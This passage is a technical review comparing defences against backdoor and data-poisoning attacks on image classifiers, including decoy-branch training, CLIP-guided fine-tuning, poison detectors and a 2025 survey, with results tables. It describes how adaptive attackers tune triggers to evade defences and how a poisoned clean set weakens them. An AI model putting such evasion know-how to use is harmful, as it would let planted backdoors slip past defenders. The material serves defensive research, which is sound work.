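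Clean-label poison should pass this filter easily, because the neighbours of a patched aeroplane are also aeroplanes. An attacker can also target the feature learning. The CTRL attack does this to networks trained without labels, by hiding its trigger in a picture's colour frequencies. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it had an ASR of more than 80% after poisoning 1% of the unlabelled pictures.

### Diverting the backdoor into a decoy branch

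These methods try to find the poisoned examples. Zhu and colleagues instead leave them in the dataset and try to control which part of the network learns from them. They add a shallow side branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. Early in training, the side branch had a higher attack success rate (ASR) and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. A few layers are enough to learn a trigger, but recognising objects such as cats and aeroplanes takes more layers.

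Left alone, the main branch would eventually learn the backdoor as well. To prevent this, the defender combines the two branches' predictions with weights that depend on their entropy, or uncertainty:

main branch's weight = (main entropy) ÷ (main entropy + side entropy)

The less certain branch gets more weight. If the side branch has already learned an easy picture of a cat, the main branch gets most of the weight for that picture and so has to learn it too. This rule alone would also push triggered pictures towards the main branch. The defender therefore adds loss terms that penalise similar features or matching predictions in the two branches. Other terms keep the side branch close to what it learned earlier. After training, the defender deletes the side branch.

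The weighting strongly affects accuracy. In a test with BadNets, equal fixed weights removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy was only 82.2%. Giving the main branch 90% of the weight raised accuracy to 88.7% but left the ASR at 92.3%. With the entropy rule, accuracy was about 90% and the ASR was zero. The method took 27% longer than ordinary training, while DBD took 13 times as long.

Its main weakness is its sensitivity to the size of the side branch. Any size worked against BadNets. For WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, the ASR was 1.3% with the standard two-block branch but 81.7% with one block and 80.4% with three. A small branch can't learn such a trigger reliably, while a large one learns it quickly but its predictions become so confident that the entropy rule keeps sending triggered pictures to the main branch. Zhu and colleagues set the size by a rule based on the main network's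 structure, which worked on several networks. They suggest adjusting the branch if a new attack requires it, but a real defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't measure the ASR to check whether it does.

The method also assumes that a trigger is simpler than the features of the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that triggers with more complex meaning may be harder to trap. A hat might be such a trigger.

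### What the defender has to trust instead

Most of these methods need the poisoned training data, and many also need control of the training. Someone who downloads a finished model has neither. Zhu and colleagues showed that their decoy works when a defender fine-tunes a clean pretrained model on poisoned data, with the ASR on ImageNet falling from about 97% to 1.3% or less. But if the backdoor were already in the main network, deleting the side branch would not remove it.

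Xu and colleagues' CLIP-guided defence, CGD, needs a pretrained model from elsewhere. Its filter, described earlier, uses CLIP to catch dirty-label and clean-image attacks, and the suspect model's early learning to catch clean-label ones. The defender then fine-tunes the suspect model with three aims:

(fit the pictures that look clean) + 0.025 × (unlearn the labels of the flagged pictures) + 0.0005 × (copy CLIP's answers for the flagged pictures)

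All three matter, despite the small weights. Fitting only the clean-looking images left an average ASR of 86.3%. Adding the unlearning reduced it to 53.5%, and adding CLIP's outputs as well reduced it to 0.1%.

The defender therefore relies on CLIP both to find poisoned pictures and to correct the model. Xu and colleagues used a version trained on LAION-2B, a larger dataset related to one of the web datasets that Carlini and colleagues found open to poisoning.

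Xu and colleagues tested what happens if CLIP itself has a backdoor. CLIP's backdoor used a different trigger from the one in the suspect data, the same trigger with a different target class, or the same trigger with the same target. The attack success rate never exceeded 0.6%. But all three tests used BadNets, which the suspect model's own early learning can reveal without CLIP's help. A clean-image attack would be a harder test, because only CLIP could then be expected to detect the poison.

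CLIP doesn't have to be very accurate for the defence to work. When Xu and colleagues added noise to its outputs until it classified only 7.5% of Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, every attack still had an ASR of 5% or less. However, one attack had an ASR of 100% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. CLIP's accuracy on SVHN was 13.4%, not much better than guessing among ten digits. A defender with an unusual dataset, such as medical scans, should first check that CLIP can classify it at all.

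### Attackers who can see the training data

An attacker who supplies the training set can see all the data these defenders use, but not the model they will train, because that depends on random starting weights and the order of the examples.

Zhu and colleagues tested three attackers who had the clean version of the dataset and knew the architecture and the decoy method. Each tuned a trigger on a substitute model and changed no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range.

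| What the attacker tried to do | ASR before the defence | ASR with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down the learning of poisoned pictures | 99.99% | 0% |
| Stop the side branch from learning them | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make their features resemble those of clean pictures | 80.84% | 1.90% |

These results are less decisive than they look. The figures in the middle column appear to come from the attacker's substitute model, which was trained together with the trigger for ten passes, rather than from a new model trained normally on the poisoned data. In the first test, clean accuracy was 88.2% before the defence and 94.5% with it, which would be strange if the defence were the only difference. Zhu and colleagues think the triggers lose much of their effect on a newly trained model. If so, the attack might have failed even without a defence.

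The second test is better evidence for the decoy. Zhu and colleagues observed that the side branch still absorbed the poisoned pictures early in training, although the attacker had designed the trigger to prevent that. The backdoor therefore did form, and the defender removed it with the branch.

The attacker in the self-supervised cleansing test, who also had the training set, used a substitute for the defender's feature extractor to design a patch that moved pictures of other classes towards the average features of the target class. Here the undefended rates do belong to successful attacks. The last two columns are two versions of the filter, one that counts neighbours and one that uses a similarity score for each class:

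| Patch size in pixels | ASR, no defence | ASR, neighbours | ASR, similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 96.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 11.8% | 32.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 99.9% | 33.4% | 37.9% |

The defence still blocked most of the attack, but a success rate of one in three would be enough for many attackers. An ordinary 3 × 3 patch had an ASR of 4.2% with the neighbour filter, so tuning the patch roughly doubled the ASR. The largest patch covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 picture and would be easy to see. The paper includes no test of an ordinary patch that large, so some of the largest patch's advantage may come from its size rather than its design.

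Both defences therefore benefited from the gap between the attacker's substitute model and the model the defender trained. An attacker with more computing power could tune one trigger against many substitutes at once, which might narrow that gap.

### Results on the same tests

Papers on different defences use different attacks and poisoning rates, so a fair comparison has to test several defences under the same conditions. Pan and colleagues did this for transfer learning, in which the defender fine-tunes a clean pretrained model on a poisoned dataset. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only its last layer. The table gives the percentage of poisoned pictures each detector found, and the last column gives the average percentage of clean pictures it wrongly flagged.

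| Detector | Clean pictures | BadNets, whole model | Sleeper Agent, whole model | Blended, last layer | Hidden Trigger, last layer | Average found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | None | 82.3 | 39.2 | 11.6 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 15.6 |
| Activation clustering | None | 21.6 | 57.2 | 0.6 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 40.0 |
| ABL | None | 59.8 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 14.5 |
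| Spectre | 1,000 | 85.1 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 11.3 |
| Beatrix | 1,000 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 13.1 | 89.6 | 58.5 | 14.5 |
| STRIP | 1,000 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 67.1 | 35.6 | 55.2 | 11.1 |
| Confusion training | 1,000 | 94.6 | 78.0 | 0 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 5.3 |
| ASSET | 1,000, unlabelled | 98.7 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 0.5 |

Spectre and Beatrix look for unusual features, as spectral signatures does. Confusion training adds clean pictures with random labels to the training data, so the model can't learn the ordinary task but can still learn the backdoor.

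Every detector with a clean set found more poison on average than any detector without one, although STRIP beat ABL by only half a point. Pan and colleagues explain the poor results of feature-based methods much as Zhang and colleagues did, saying that a pretrained model's features don't separate poisoned pictures from clean ones.

Finding most of the poisoned pictures is often useless. In the BadNets test, about 900 of the roughly 4,500 pictures in the fine-tuning set were poisoned. Spectral signatures found 82.3% of the poisoned pictures and left about 160, and the attack success rate was 97.4%, compared with 97.5% without a defence.

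ASSET's lead also depends on how it is tested. Pan and colleagues, who designed ASSET, drew its clean set and the fine-tuning data from the same CIFAR-10 test pictures, so the two matched very closely. In Zhang and colleagues' transfer-learning tests with a frozen encoder, ASSET found only 32% of the BadNets poison using a clean set of the same size.

Xu et al. and Zhu et al. both compared defences for models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and their tests overlap enough to put in one table. It gives average attack success rates over 11 attacks for Xu et al. and 10 for Zhu et al. A dash means that the study did not include that defence.

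| Defence | Clean data, as a share of the training set | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 97.2% | 94.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 5% | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| MCR | 5% | 56.2% | – |
| I-BAU | 5% | 19.6% | – |
| ANP | 5% | 11.2% | – |
| NAD | 5% | – | 10.3% |
| PDB | 10% | – | 1.5% |
| ASD | 0.2% | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| ABL | None | 43.7% | 28.2% |
| DBD | None | 42.7% | 21.2% |
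| D-BR | None | 46.1% | – |
| PIPD | None | 20.3% | 5.3% |
| CGD | None, but needs CLIP | 0.2% | – |
| Decoy branch | None | – | 0.4% |

NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses that copy to retrain the original. In PDB, the defender plants a second backdoor that overrides the attacker's. PIPD separates the poisoned examples from the rest in several rounds.

Among the older methods, neither family is clearly better. ANP and PDB had low ASRs, but ANP reduced clean accuracy from about 92% to 86%, and PDB reduced it from 94.5% to 81.7%. PIPD, which uses no clean data, kept clean accuracy above 91% in both comparisons. In each comparison, the paper's own method had the lowest ASR, which is normal in this literature and a reason to wait for independent tests.

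Defences that need no clean set can reduce accuracy when the data has not been poisoned, and a defender has no way of knowing whether it has. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured 91.2% accuracy with no defence and about 70% with either ABL or DBD, which always treat some of the data as poisoned. Clean-set defences scored between 82% and 87%, and the decoy method scored 90.4%.

### The 2025 review

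Abad and colleagues, who had no new defence to promote, reviewed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 60% of the defences work on a trained model and 33% act during training. Only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet, and around 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). According to the review's introduction, researchers almost never test defences against such attackers, which doesn't match the review's own count. But the 58% includes every paper whose attacker adapts to the defence in some way, so it doesn't measure how demanding the tests were.

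Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences, using the default settings from each defence's published code. The table shows some of the results at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and network types. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | Needs clean data | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Yes | 64.5 / 33.2 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
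| I-BAU | Yes | 40.2 / 24.6 | 2.1 / 0.9 |
| PDB | Yes | 64.8 / 36.7 | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | Yes | 55.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 2.9 |
| CBD | No | 59.9 / 46.0 | 32.7 / 27.8 |
| Spectral signatures | No | 57.9 / 63.5 | 16.0 / 84.6 |
| Incompatibility clustering | No | 68.5 / 65.7 | Did not finish |
| Meta-Sift | No | 12.3 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 0.2 |

Trap and Replace, an earlier version of the decoy idea, traps the backdoor in the last part of the network, then replaces that part with one trained on clean pictures. CBD trains the model to avoid the features that a backdoor relies on. Incompatibility clustering looks for groups of examples that don't help the model learn the others.

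On CIFAR-100, the four clean-set defences had lower ASRs than every other method in the table except Meta-Sift, whose accuracy was too low to be useful. Without a defence, accuracy on unpoisoned data averaged about 80%. On ImageNet, nearly every defence failed. I-BAU's ASR of 0.9% doesn't show that it worked, because its model classified only 2% of ordinary images correctly and so would seldom predict the target class either. These failures may be partly due to the default settings, which most of the defences' designers had chosen for smaller datasets.

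Of the 15 defences, only Meta-Sift combined a low ASR with useful accuracy on ImageNet. But the ImageNet results cover only three dirty-label attacks, because the study's other two attacks, including the clean-label attack Narcissus, didn't work on ImageNet even without a defence.

On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus did work, Meta-Sift's accuracy against it fell below 10%. Meta-Sift's accuracy was only 12.6% even without an attack, so the way the defence was set up for that dataset is a likelier cause than the clean-label attack. Meta-Sift only selects pictures, and someone still has to train a model on them. If the selection contained 1,000 pictures, for example, that would be ten for each of CIFAR-100's classes, far too few to train a good model from scratch.

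CGD, which the review did not include, also has good results on ImageNet, as Meta-Sift does. Xu and colleagues tested CGD there against three attacks, one of them clean-label. The attack success rate was at most 0.5%, and accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points.

Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. For more than half of the defences, the ASR varied widely from run to run, so small differences in any of these tables may be due to chance.

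None of the four comparisons varied the attacker's access to the clean set. Every defence that needed clean data got unpoisoned examples that the attacker had not used to tune the attack, which is the best case for such defences. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the four defences with 5% clean data had an average ASR of about 30%, compared with 36% for the seven older defences without any, a lead of six points. In Zeng and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, eight poisoned pictures in a clean set of 1,000 raised I-BAU's ASR by 69 points.
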